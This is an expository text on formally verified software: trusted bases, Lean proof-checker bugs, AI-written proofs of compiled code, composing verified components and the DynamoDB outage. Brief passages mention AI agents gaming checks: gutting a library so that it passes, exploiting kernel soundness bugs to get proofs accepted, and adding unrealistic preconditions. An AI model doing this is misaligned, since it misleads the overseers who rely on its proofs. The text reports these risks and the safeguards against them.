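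## What must be trusted beneath the proof

Even if a team has the right specification for its data store and a proof checker accepts the proof, the store still depends on software and hardware that the proof assumes to be correct. These make up the trusted base, and a fault in any part of it can void the guarantee.

| Layer | What it has to do | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Reject every invalid proof | It accepts a proof of a false theorem |
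| Definitions and axioms | Mean what their names suggest, without contradictions | Two axioms contradict each other, so every theorem has a proof |
| Translator or compiler | Produce a program that does the same as the proved code | It removes a comparison that the code needs |
| Language runtime | Manage memory while the program runs | It reserves too little memory, so one value overwrites another |
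| Operating system | Run programs, and read and write files | It reports that the 5 is on disk when it isn't |
| Hardware | Execute instructions and preserve data | A bit flips in memory |
| Unproved code for network and disk | Turn messages into bytes and back, and save data | It treats half a message as a whole one |

Engineers call the code in the last row the *shim*. It is often only a few hundred lines long, and teams tend to write their own.

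### Sixteen bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in the three systems whose proofs researchers had written by hand. They read the code and the specifications, and wrote tests for individual components. They also ran the servers with a tool that reordered and duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and made calls to the operating system fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for bugs already known from unverified systems.

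| Layer | Bugs found | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Shim and its runtime | 11 | Servers crash, hang, lose data or return wrong answers |
| Verification tools | 3 | Faulty programs can pass, or the solver doesn't run |
| Specification | 2 | Faulty programs can pass |
| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

The last row is the most encouraging because the team searched for more than eight months and specifically looked for mistakes in the protocols.

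Eight of the eleven shim bugs were in Verdi and three were in Chapar. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code, had none. Some bugs came from wrong assumptions about the disk. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it emptied the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Others came from wrong assumptions about the network. Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, which can deliver a packet twice. If an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and could overwrite a newer value. The lock server had the same problem with duplicated grants. In both cases, the theorem was true but its assumption about the environment was false.

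One crash happened in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. If a Verdi replica fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader called this function to list the missing entries. The function called itself for each entry, and the leader ran out of stack memory. The lagging replica could then crash each new leader in turn and bring down the whole system. The proof was still valid, because it didn't cover the function's memory use.

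The bugs in the verification tools did not make any server fail, but one of them could make the proofs worthless. IronFleet's build tool ran Dafny on each file and read its output. If the solver Z3 crashed, Dafny first printed a line with the number of errors found so far and then a line about the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the first line, so it accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood, whenever Z3 crashed. In the version the IronFleet team distributed, Z3 crashed every time because the package contained incompatible libraries.

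The specification of IronFleet's replicated system did not require a request to take effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to disable the filter for duplicate requests, and the result still passed verification. A counter built on such a system could count one visitor twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this and that their understanding of linearizability doesn't include the once-only requirement. They added a comment to the code explaining the limit.

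To see what bugs look like without proofs, the team sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. These counts can't be compared directly with those for the verified systems, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users to report bugs. But they suggest that a proof of the protocol would address about 2% of the bugs in the sample, whereas 70% were in storage on a single computer or in management tools.

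Fonseca and colleagues concluded that developers should test the assumptions that proofs depend on. Their testing toolkit, which focuses on the boundary between proved and unproved code, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They did not look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware, so the study can't show how reliable those layers are.

### A compression library written by AI agents

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a blog post from April, describes an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know anyone had verified the code, then told the agent to look for flaws. The agent mainly used *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers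 of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Its 16 fuzzers completed 105 million runs in about 19 hours.

The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two faults elsewhere. The first was in lean-zip's unverified code for reading ZIP archives. A 156-byte ZIP file with a stated content size of several exabytes would make lean-zip try to reserve that much memory and crash.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, so it affected other Lean programs too. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It did this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at 2<sup>64</sup>. If a file's stated size was 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes, the sum came to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then copied the file's contents into them, overwriting adjacent memory. Attackers can often use such an overflow to take control of a program.

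As in 2017, the verified part held, and both faults were in code that the theorem didn't cover. The second fault is more worrying because Lean's own proof checker runs on the same runtime.

### When the proof checker accepts a false theorem

Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least five bugs that let invalid proofs past its proof checker. In December 2025, Kleppmann had called it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past a proof checker. Each bug let somebody prove "False", a statement that has no valid proof and implies every other statement, including that a faulty store is correct.

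The best-known case began on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. It had no placeholders. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), the developers pushed a fix within an hour.

The bug concerned data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. According to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel handled some of these types incompletely, so part of a definition could bypass the type checker. A malicious program could use this gap to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement.

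A second checker can protect against some kernel bugs. For proofs that might be written to deceive, Lean's developers recommend comparator, which isolates the kernel that checks a proof from the program that produced it. But comparator uses Lean's own kernel by default, so it can have the same bugs. Other checkers, such as nanoda and lean4lean, implement Lean's rules independently. A false proof has to get past every checker in use, which is harder if their bugs differ.

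| Bug in Lean | Who found it | What other checks did |
|---|---|---|
| Some definitions could contain undefined variables (July) | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was not affected |
| Part of a nested data type bypassed the type checker (July) | Ramana Kumar | Comparator was affected; nanoda did not have the bug |
| Whether two expressions counted as equal depended on earlier questions (September) | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
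| The kernel skipped a check when it could not tell whether something was a proposition (September) | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; lean4lean probably does not have the bug |
| A 32-bit counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory (September) | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were not affected |

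Independent checkers would have caught most of these, but they have bugs too. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the July bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developers had only just fixed. In the fourth case, the two checkers had the same bug. The library that Lean uses for large whole numbers is also part of the trusted base. Since September, Lean has required a newer version because bugs in older ones could lead to false results in rare cases.

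None of this makes ordinary proofs suspect. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says that the three September bugs need a deliberately constructed input, and the release notes for both July bugs describe an attack by a malicious program. Kleppmann's argument therefore still works for a language model that makes a mistake, since a nonsensical proof is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident. The argument is weaker for an agent that looks for any way to get its proof accepted, as some agents have done. Language models helped people find at least four of the five bugs, so an agent might find others. As a safeguard, anyone who has kept a proof can check it again after each fix.

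### What "checked in Lean" leaves to the reader

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends several tests before anyone relies on an AI-generated Lean proof. The first is whether the statement in Lean matches the claim in words. OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

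Checking the statement can be a lot of work, because its meaning depends on every definition it uses. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which has one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof worked, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

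He then asks whether the code compiles. His own computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which he could compile it himself. Few readers can do this, so most have to trust whoever ran the check.

The definitions for a distributed store include descriptions of the network and perhaps the disk and processor. Unlike the definition of a mathematical group, these descriptions can be wrong about the physical world, and a successful proof is much weaker evidence that they are correct. Chapar's proof succeeded even though its description of the network did not fit UDP.

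### Proofs about compiled code

One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove the theorem about the compiled bytes that the processor executes. A compiler mistake then can't invalidate the theorem. If the compiler drops a comparison that the program needs, the proof fails. This approach requires a formal description of the processor, but not of C or Rust.

Proving properties of compiled code used to be impractical, because a few lines of source code can turn into many instructions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest attempt so far, made with Theorem, a formal methods firm. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude proved properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq.

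The team avoided writing a specification for each library by reusing existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project has a *fuzz harness* for each of these libraries, a small program that passes any given string of bytes to the library. Fuzzers run the harness on as many strings as they can. Claude instead had to prove that it would work for all of them. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure:

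1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds instructions that make the program crash if it accesses memory illegally or does something the C language leaves undefined.
2. A tool combines this program with formal descriptions of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem automatically.
3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq checks it.
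4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, and the tool generates a new theorem for the repaired program.

The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without illegal memory accesses or failed assertions. It must hold for every operating system response that the description of Linux allows. Some harnesses also check that the library does its job, for example by decompressing what it has just compressed, and the theorem then covers that too.

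In the fourth step, Claude could cheat by changing the library so that it does almost nothing and never crashes. The team therefore penalised changes, rewarded proofs about which inputs a change affects, and logged all changes for auditing.

Claude covered 239 harnesses in a few weeks and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, so fuzzers are unlikely to find them. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), mentions a vulnerability in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. It also reports a more demanding proof, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its data format.

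EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the main limits. The programs use a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and the proofs don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. Those binaries differ from the ones the proofs cover, which puts the compiler back in the trusted base. They also usually lack the extra instructions that turn illegal memory accesses into crashes.

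*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step towards closing this gap. Two security companies, Zellic and V12, proved in Lean how a small x86 program behaves from start to finish, including glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. This is much harder on x86 than on RISC-V. The function that compares two pieces of text has 14 RISC-V instructions in the simple C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, while the version that glibc chooses on Zellic and V12's processor has 316. The theorem assumes one particular processor and that requests to Linux for memory always succeed. It also doesn't rule out a crash during start-up.

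### A bug that the harness never reaches

Lim and colleagues have a different objection to the Anthropic and Theorem proofs: a harness usually calls the library in one fixed way, so the theorem covers only that way of using it. This objection would remain even if everyone used RISC-V.

They illustrate this with a small made-up library for reading data in pieces. A program opens some data, calls a read function any number of times, and then closes the data. Suppose the data has 64 bytes and the program requests 40. The library copies bytes 0 to 39 and records that it has reached position 40. If the program requests another 40, the library should return only the 24 bytes that are left. But it compares the request with the total size, 64, instead of with 24, so it also copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data.

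The harness for this library opens the data, reads it once and closes it. The first read always starts at position 0, where the remaining size equals the total size, so the bug can't occur. The theorem that the harness never crashes is true for all inputs, although any ordinary program that reads twice would trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that treat their input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close". The harnesses allow every sequence that follows the library's rules and reject any that doesn't, such as reading before opening. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. These proofs will be harder, because they have to cover sequences of any length. Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write harnesses for 29 libraries, checked them by hand, and published them as a challenge for others.

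### Signal and xv6

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code also proves theorems about compiled programs, but about security instead of crashes. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code's agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. It gives the proof's length as over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. As in the Anthropic and Theorem project, the theorem is about a small program built around the library. It covers sessions and messages between two people, but not the rest of Signal's library.

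Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents then took four weeks to prove it. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that about 1% of the code needed human review. As a test, the team put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. Both times, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is useful evidence that the specification can distinguish secure code from insecure code, although two bugs are a small sample.

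Both projects still trust a description of the operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, removed this assumption by verifying xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. The theorem is about the compiled kernel and its accompanying disk image, so the compiler does not have to be trusted.

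One consequence is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system never prints anything except "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. For this to be true, the kernel has to start the program, keep its memory separate from that of other programs, and handle interrupts from devices, all while running on eight processor cores at the same time. It also has to recover if the power fails at any moment.

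The two researchers planned the proof in detail and had Claude Code write most of it. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. seL4 needed about a tenth as many lines of proof per line of code, but its original proof covered C code and relied on a much simpler model of the hardware.

The proof exposed 11 bugs in xv6. It also exposed a bug in Sail RISC-V, the formal description of the processor published by the organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard, and another in the tool that translates this description into Lean. These two bugs are more surprising because they were in the kind of component whose correctness is assumed in other proofs. A theorem that relied on the faulty part of the description would have been valid but might not have been true of a real processor.

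Kaashoek and Zeldovich still trust Rocq, the corrected description of the processor, and their own description of memory and devices. This last description allows only some of the ways processors can reorder memory accesses. The theorem covers only safety, so the researchers ran xv6 to show that it produces output. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets. The devices they describe include serial ports and a disk but no network card, which is a further gap for distributed systems.

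### Naming the property and the trusted base

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop using the term "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program have been proved, and list everything the proof trusts. Readers could once assume that a verified system had a meaningful theorem, because the work took years, other researchers reviewed it, and the original researchers' reputations were at stake. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software perhaps a thousandfold, so this kind of review can't keep up.

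He also thinks a bug report is easier to trust than a proof, because anyone can look at it and see the program fail. A proof is a claim about all possible runs, and a mistake in a definition, the hardware description or the proof checker can undermine it. Proofs about compiled code remove some of these risks, but he considers the trusted base "still huge".

Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, discusses SP1 Hypercube, a system for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In October 2025, its developers announced a project to formally verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" in Lean. The proofs established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, but somebody later found a bug in the system. A reader of the announcement could easily have expected the proofs to guarantee more than they did.

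More precise labels would also have helped with the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied. Verdi's might have read, "The replicas' answers match those of a single machine, assuming that Rocq, the translation to OCaml and the OCaml runtime are correct, that the program never runs out of memory, and that a crash never leaves a disk write half finished." The last two assumptions were false, and a tester who read them could have checked both in an afternoon. But a team can list only the assumptions it knows about, and the Verdi team probably did not realize that its disk code assumed anything about half-finished writes.

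Keles's point about size is less convincing because a layer's size is a poor guide to its risk. Linux has millions of lines of code, but it runs on so many computers that people are likely to notice mistakes in its common functions. Verdi's shim was tiny, but hardly anyone used it. Leip adds that the work on the proof checker and the description of the processor only has to be done once, since many proofs can share them. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich corrected the description of RISC-V, they improved it for every later proof that uses it, while each team with its own shim has to find its own mistakes.

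## Joining verified parts into one system

A large online service consists of many programs that different teams write and change. Proving something about all of them at once, as the Raft proofs do for one protocol, soon becomes too much work. Engineers can instead prove each part correct separately and then show that the parts fit together. But almost every part relies on others to work properly, so its proof has to make assumptions about how they behave.

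*Assume-guarantee reasoning* makes these assumptions explicit. Each part's theorem has the form "if the neighbours satisfy E, this part satisfies M". If each part's assumptions follow from the other parts' guarantees, all the guarantees should hold for the whole system, but whether they do depends on the kind of property guaranteed.

### Two programs that copy each other

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) explains this with two tiny programs. Program C has an output c, program D has an output d, and both outputs start at 0. C repeatedly copies d into c, and D repeatedly copies c into d.

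Suppose program C guarantees that c stays 0 as long as d does, and program D guarantees that d stays 0 as long as c does. We can conclude by induction that both stay 0 forever, even though the reasoning looks circular. Both are 0 at the start. If both have been 0 up to some step, each program's assumption has held so far, so both are still 0 after the next step.

To make the induction work, Abadi and Lamport require each guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than its assumption. Reading "as long as" to mean only "if d is always 0, then c is always 0" would be too weak. Suppose a faulty C sets c to 1 for no reason, and D then copies the 1 into d. C still satisfies this weaker statement because d is not always 0, and D satisfies its own version because c is not always 0. The stronger requirement catches the fault because C changed c while d was still 0.

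Now suppose C guarantees that c eventually becomes 1 if d eventually does, and D guarantees the same with c and d swapped. The copying programs satisfy both statements, yet both outputs stay at 0 forever. The induction fails here because neither program breaks its guarantee at any particular step, since it could always output the 1 later.

The same thing can happen in a data centre after a power cut. If the storage service waits for the login service to start, and the login service waits for the storage service, neither will ever start, even though each would start if the other did.

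Liveness guarantees therefore need an ordering. If the storage service can start without the login service, it starts first and the login service follows. Circular dependencies are also acceptable if something shrinks each time around. For example, one function can check whether n is even by calling another to check whether n − 1 is odd, and that one can call the first with n − 2. Each function returns an answer only if the other does, but the number gets smaller with every call until it reaches 0. Tsay has published composition rules that allow liveness properties as assumptions.

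A proof about one process may rely on very little information about the others. Abadi and Lamport describe a program that finds the greatest common divisor of a and b by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger. One process changes a and another changes b. A more realistic version of the first process copies b into a private variable and then subtracts the copy from a, which would go wrong if b changed in between. The proof for this process relies on only one fact about the second, that it never changes b while a is larger. Programmers can rewrite the second process completely, and the proof remains valid as long as that fact is still true.

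### Correct parts that fail together

Two parts can each meet their specifications and still fail together if their assumptions don't match. Here are some simple examples:

| Subject | One part | The other part | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries | A shop's website resends a payment if it gets no reply within two seconds | The payment service treats every request as a new payment | A slow reply makes the customer pay twice |
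| Clocks | A lock server ends a lease ten seconds after sending the grant | The client counts ten seconds from when the grant arrives | Two clients think they hold the lock |
| Units | A settings file gives a timeout of 30, meaning seconds | A library reads the number as milliseconds | Almost every request times out |
| Message order | A bank's website sends "open account" and then "deposit $10" | The accounts service ignores deposits to unknown accounts | The deposit disappears if it arrives first |

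Trying to prove that the parts fit would expose most of these mistakes. For instance, the proof would fail if the payment service assumes that each payment arrives once, because the website's behaviour doesn't imply that. The mistake about units is easier to miss, because if both specifications call the number "timeout" and neither states a unit, both values are 30 and the proof checker accepts the proof.

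Parts can also interfere through something that no specification mentions. Two services that each need 6 gigabytes of memory may both be correct, but they can't run together on a machine with 8. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily specifications leave out resources. The paper's AI agent wrote verified Dafny solutions to 127 easy and medium problems from programming contests. On the contests' own tests, 38 solutions passed, 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications covered only the answers, so the agent was free to choose slow methods that were easier to verify. Some of the slowness also came from translating Dafny into Python.

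Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, describes a mismatch between two features. Monad processes many transactions in parallel, using account balances that may be out of date. Originally, it reran a transaction whenever a balance the transaction had read later changed. To avoid needless reruns, one team made a transaction that needs only 1 MON (the blockchain's currency) record "at least 1 MON" instead of the exact balance. After that, any code that read a balance had to record the condition it needed the balance to meet.

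Meanwhile, other programmers were writing a check that keeps enough money in each account to pay fees. Their code read balances without recording a condition, because nobody had clearly told them about the new rule. On a test network, one computer crashed when a transaction couldn't pay its fee. The company had already proved in Rocq that the design of the fee check was correct, but had not proved that the C++ code matched it. Claude Opus 4.8 did not find the bug in the code and the design document until the team gave it a formal specification of the function and asked for a counterexample. Category Labs has since changed the code for reading balances so that callers cannot use it incorrectly.

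### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

On 19 October 2025, programs in Amazon's Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB, the database service that the lease client can use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's system for looking up the addresses behind a name.

A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic for each name, or *endpoint*. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in different locations and apply the plans. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. After it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own.

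With made-up plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the current plan, and then gets delayed.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans, and Enactor B applies plan 150 to every endpoint.
3. B starts deleting old plans. At the same moment, A reaches DynamoDB's main endpoint and replaces plan 150 with plan 100.
4. B deletes plan 100 because it is so old. The main endpoint now has no addresses.
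5. With its active plan missing, the system is in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor can apply another plan. People have to repair it by hand.

Each part behaved sensibly under its own assumption. Deleting old plans is safe if none of them is in use, and checking once is safe if no other Enactor applies a newer plan between the check and the write. But the Enactors were independent by design, so nothing guaranteed this, and any attempt to prove that the parts fit together would have failed at that point.

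DNS was working again by 2:25 a.m., less than three hours after the outage began, but the failure had spread to other services. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had expired. So many servers needed new ones that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, which kept the system overloaded until engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines. When EC2 could launch virtual machines again, a backlog delayed their network settings. Load balancers, which distribute traffic, tested these machines before they were reachable and then took healthy capacity out of service. This left Lambda, which runs customers' code, with too few machines. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

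For each step, one can ask what specification would have excluded it:

| What went wrong | A specification that excludes it |
|---|---|
| An old plan replaced a newer one | The plan number at an endpoint never goes down |
| An Enactor deleted a plan in use | No Enactor deletes a plan that any endpoint is using |
| The main endpoint had no addresses | Every endpoint always has at least one address |
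| No Enactor could apply later plans | From any state, even an inconsistent one, a valid plan eventually reaches every endpoint |
| EC2 could not renew its leases after DynamoDB returned | Once DynamoDB is back, every server has a lease within a stated time, even if all leases have expired |
| Load balancers removed healthy machines | No machine enters service before its network settings arrive, and failed tests never remove more than a stated share of capacity |

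The first three rows are ordinary safety properties. If each Enactor deletes all plans older than its own, a model checker should be able to find the race in a formal model with two Enactors and three plans. One fix would be to compare the plan numbers and replace the plan in one indivisible step, much as the lease client's fenced writes check the owner. Amazon engineers, including DynamoDB's, use the P language to reason about their designs, according to Brooker and Desai, but AWS doesn't say whether anyone had modelled the DNS automation.

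The fourth row is harder because it includes states that the designers believed impossible. After a proof that Enactors never delete an active plan, a normal liveness proof can ignore the state in which the active plan is missing. But an operator's mistake or a damaged disk could still cause that state, so recovery is worth requiring separately.

The last two rows describe relations between services. A theorem about EC2 that assumed DynamoDB was always available would have remained true that night but been useless. To cover the outage, the specification would have to state what EC2 does when DynamoDB is unavailable and how it recovers. The load balancers' problem was partly a mismatch in definitions. EC2 could count a virtual machine as launched before its network settings had arrived, but the health tests required a machine that could respond.

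Some of the dependencies were hard to see from outside. Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, used a service in Northern Virginia to look up users' groups, so during the outage some customers in every region could not run queries. Someone reading a specification of Redshift that omitted this lookup would have had reason to think other regions were safe.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove and to test how EC2 recovers its leases.

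### How well AI agents write contracts

Within one program, the parts are functions and the agreements between them are called *contracts*. A contract has a *precondition*, which the caller must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, which the function guarantees in return. When a tool such as Dafny verifies a function that calls other functions, it uses only their contracts, not their code. A programmer can therefore rewrite a function without invalidating any other proof, as long as the new code meets the old contract.

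Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write contracts that fit together in *Local Success Does Not Compose*. Their benchmark, DafnyCOMP, had 300 Dafny programs in which two to five functions form a chain, each passing its result to the next. The team removed the contracts and asked 13 language models to restore them. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 7% of the programs when given eight attempts at each. Language models had reached about 58% or more on earlier benchmarks that mostly have single functions. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, which had 400 programs, the best score on the chains was 2%.

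The most common problem was a slightly wrong contract. If one function guarantees a result of at least 0 and the next requires an input greater than 0, verification fails even though each contract looks reasonable.

These scores probably understate what the language models could do. Claude Sonnet 4 had translated all 300 original programs into Dafny, including their contracts, working on small fragments and receiving Dafny's error messages for up to ten rounds. When it had to restore the contracts in eight independent attempts without error messages, it succeeded on 3.3%. The tasks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the missing feedback. Agarwal and colleagues' agents also failed almost completely without detailed error messages.

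Later results on real projects are much better when the specifications already exist. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) collects 849 proof tasks from verified systems written in Rust. Success rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 94% for Claude Opus 4.5, at about $14 per task for the latter. In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that success on 500 Lean tasks depended strongly on how much of the surrounding project a proof relied on, directly or indirectly.

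In *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write the contracts too. Each function in a C program gets its own agent, and only that agent can change the function's contract. The agents all start at the same time, each guessing the contracts of the functions that its own function calls, and they negotiate when a guess is wrong.

In the paper's example, a function called reverse turns a list around by repeatedly calling swap, which exchanges two entries. Three kinds of conflict can occur:

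- If reverse guarantees nothing about its result, its caller can't prove anything useful. The caller's agent asks for a stronger postcondition.
- If swap needlessly requires the first position to come after the second, reverse can't use it. The agent for reverse asks for a weaker precondition.
- If reverse doesn't require its list to be in valid memory, it can't show that swap's accesses are safe. Its agent adds this requirement, and every caller then has to satisfy it.

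The largest test was a program of over 20,000 lines that reads X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. It has 210 functions, with calls up to 16 levels deep. With Claude Opus 4.5, VERDICT proved every check for errors such as invalid memory accesses in under six hours on average, a task that had earlier taken experts months. An older tool that works upwards from the lowest functions proved 58% of these checks in almost three days. Without the requests between agents, the share of proved statements about contracts fell from 99.7% to 81% on two smaller parts of the program.

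On the full program, about 9% of the statements about contracts remained unproved, so the contracts are not yet a complete proof. The third kind of conflict also passes assumptions upwards, and those that reach the top become conditions on whoever uses the program. An agent could make its own work easier by adding a condition that real users don't satisfy. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a bug-finding system that deals with a related problem. If a model checker finds a failure that starts from unrealistic inputs, agents refine the contracts to exclude those inputs.

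VERDICT's contracts cover runtime errors in ordinary C code. They don't cover several computers exchanging messages, where a contract must also specify what happens when a reply is late or never comes.

### Verified stacks

Some teams have joined verified layers, such as an application, a compiler, an operating system and a processor, into a *stack*. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) names the CLI stack, CompCert, seL4 and CakeML as landmarks, all of which took expert teams years. CompCert took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

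Joining verified layers can reduce how much has to be trusted. A proof about compiled code relies on a description of the processor. If someone proves that the processor's circuits match that description, and a proof checker combines the two theorems, the description no longer has to be trusted. A mistake in it would either make one of the proofs fail or have no effect on the final theorem.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on this effect inside the xv6 kernel, where many Claude Code agents worked in parallel. The specifications of individual functions didn't have to be fully trustworthy, because Rocq rejects the theorem about the whole system if the specifications for two parts of the kernel conflict. As a result, people have far fewer specifications to check.

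AI agents have made such projects much cheaper. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of agent-written security software, including programs for encrypted connections and a certificate authority, and reports that the cost of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. *AI with Authority* reports that one person directing AI agents designed a chip and submitted it for manufacture in a few weeks of evenings and weekends, with a proof checker confirming the mathematics behind it. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) automatically proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on the existing seL4 proofs.

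Most verified systems still can't connect to each other in this way. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, by the formal methods company Galois, calls them "islands of trust". One proof may be in Lean and another in Rocq, or two proofs may describe the same network differently, and somebody then has to connect them.

### When a neighbour has no proof

Dividing a proof is not always worthwhile. Lamport subtitled his paper *Composition* "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". In the lock server, for example, the invariant that exactly one token exists covers the server, the clients and the network together. Verifying the server separately would require working out what it may assume about clients and messages, then proving that those assumptions hold. For a protocol of that size, a single proof is simpler. Dividing the proof is more useful when the parts are large, change often, or belong to different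 teams.

Joining verified parts into one system requires a formal contract at every interface, including those with unverified parts. Category Labs' theorem is that every transaction Monad accepts can pay its fee. The proof assumes seven properties of the code that executes transactions. The company has proved that the C++ half of the fee check matches its design, but not yet the Rust half, which decides which transactions to accept. A mistake in the Rust half could let Monad accept a transaction that cannot pay.

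A company usually can't prove anything about another company's service, because it doesn't have the code. It can write down its assumptions, test the service against them, and watch for violations while the system runs. It can also plan for those assumptions to fail, but then it has to consider wrong answers as well as missing ones. During the DynamoDB outage, AWS's customer support site moved to another region as designed. The site could also bypass the account data system if that system didn't respond, but the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

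## Delays, failures and overload

No data store can answer every request promptly and correctly whatever the network does, so no AI agent can write one with a valid proof that it will. Other failures, such as a service being overloaded by its own retries, are avoidable, but a proof doesn't cover them if the formal model leaves out time and load.

### Why agreement can take forever

Suppose several computers each start with a 0 or a 1 and have to agree on one of the two values. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one computer may crash without warning. This is true even if the network delivers every message exactly once. The theorem assumes that the computers make no random choices. It also assumes that they have no synchronised clocks and that messages can take arbitrarily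 long, so a computer can't tell whether another has crashed or is just slow.

The proof shows how unlucky timing can keep the computers undecided forever. A state is "open" if the computers could still end up with either value. The proof has two steps.

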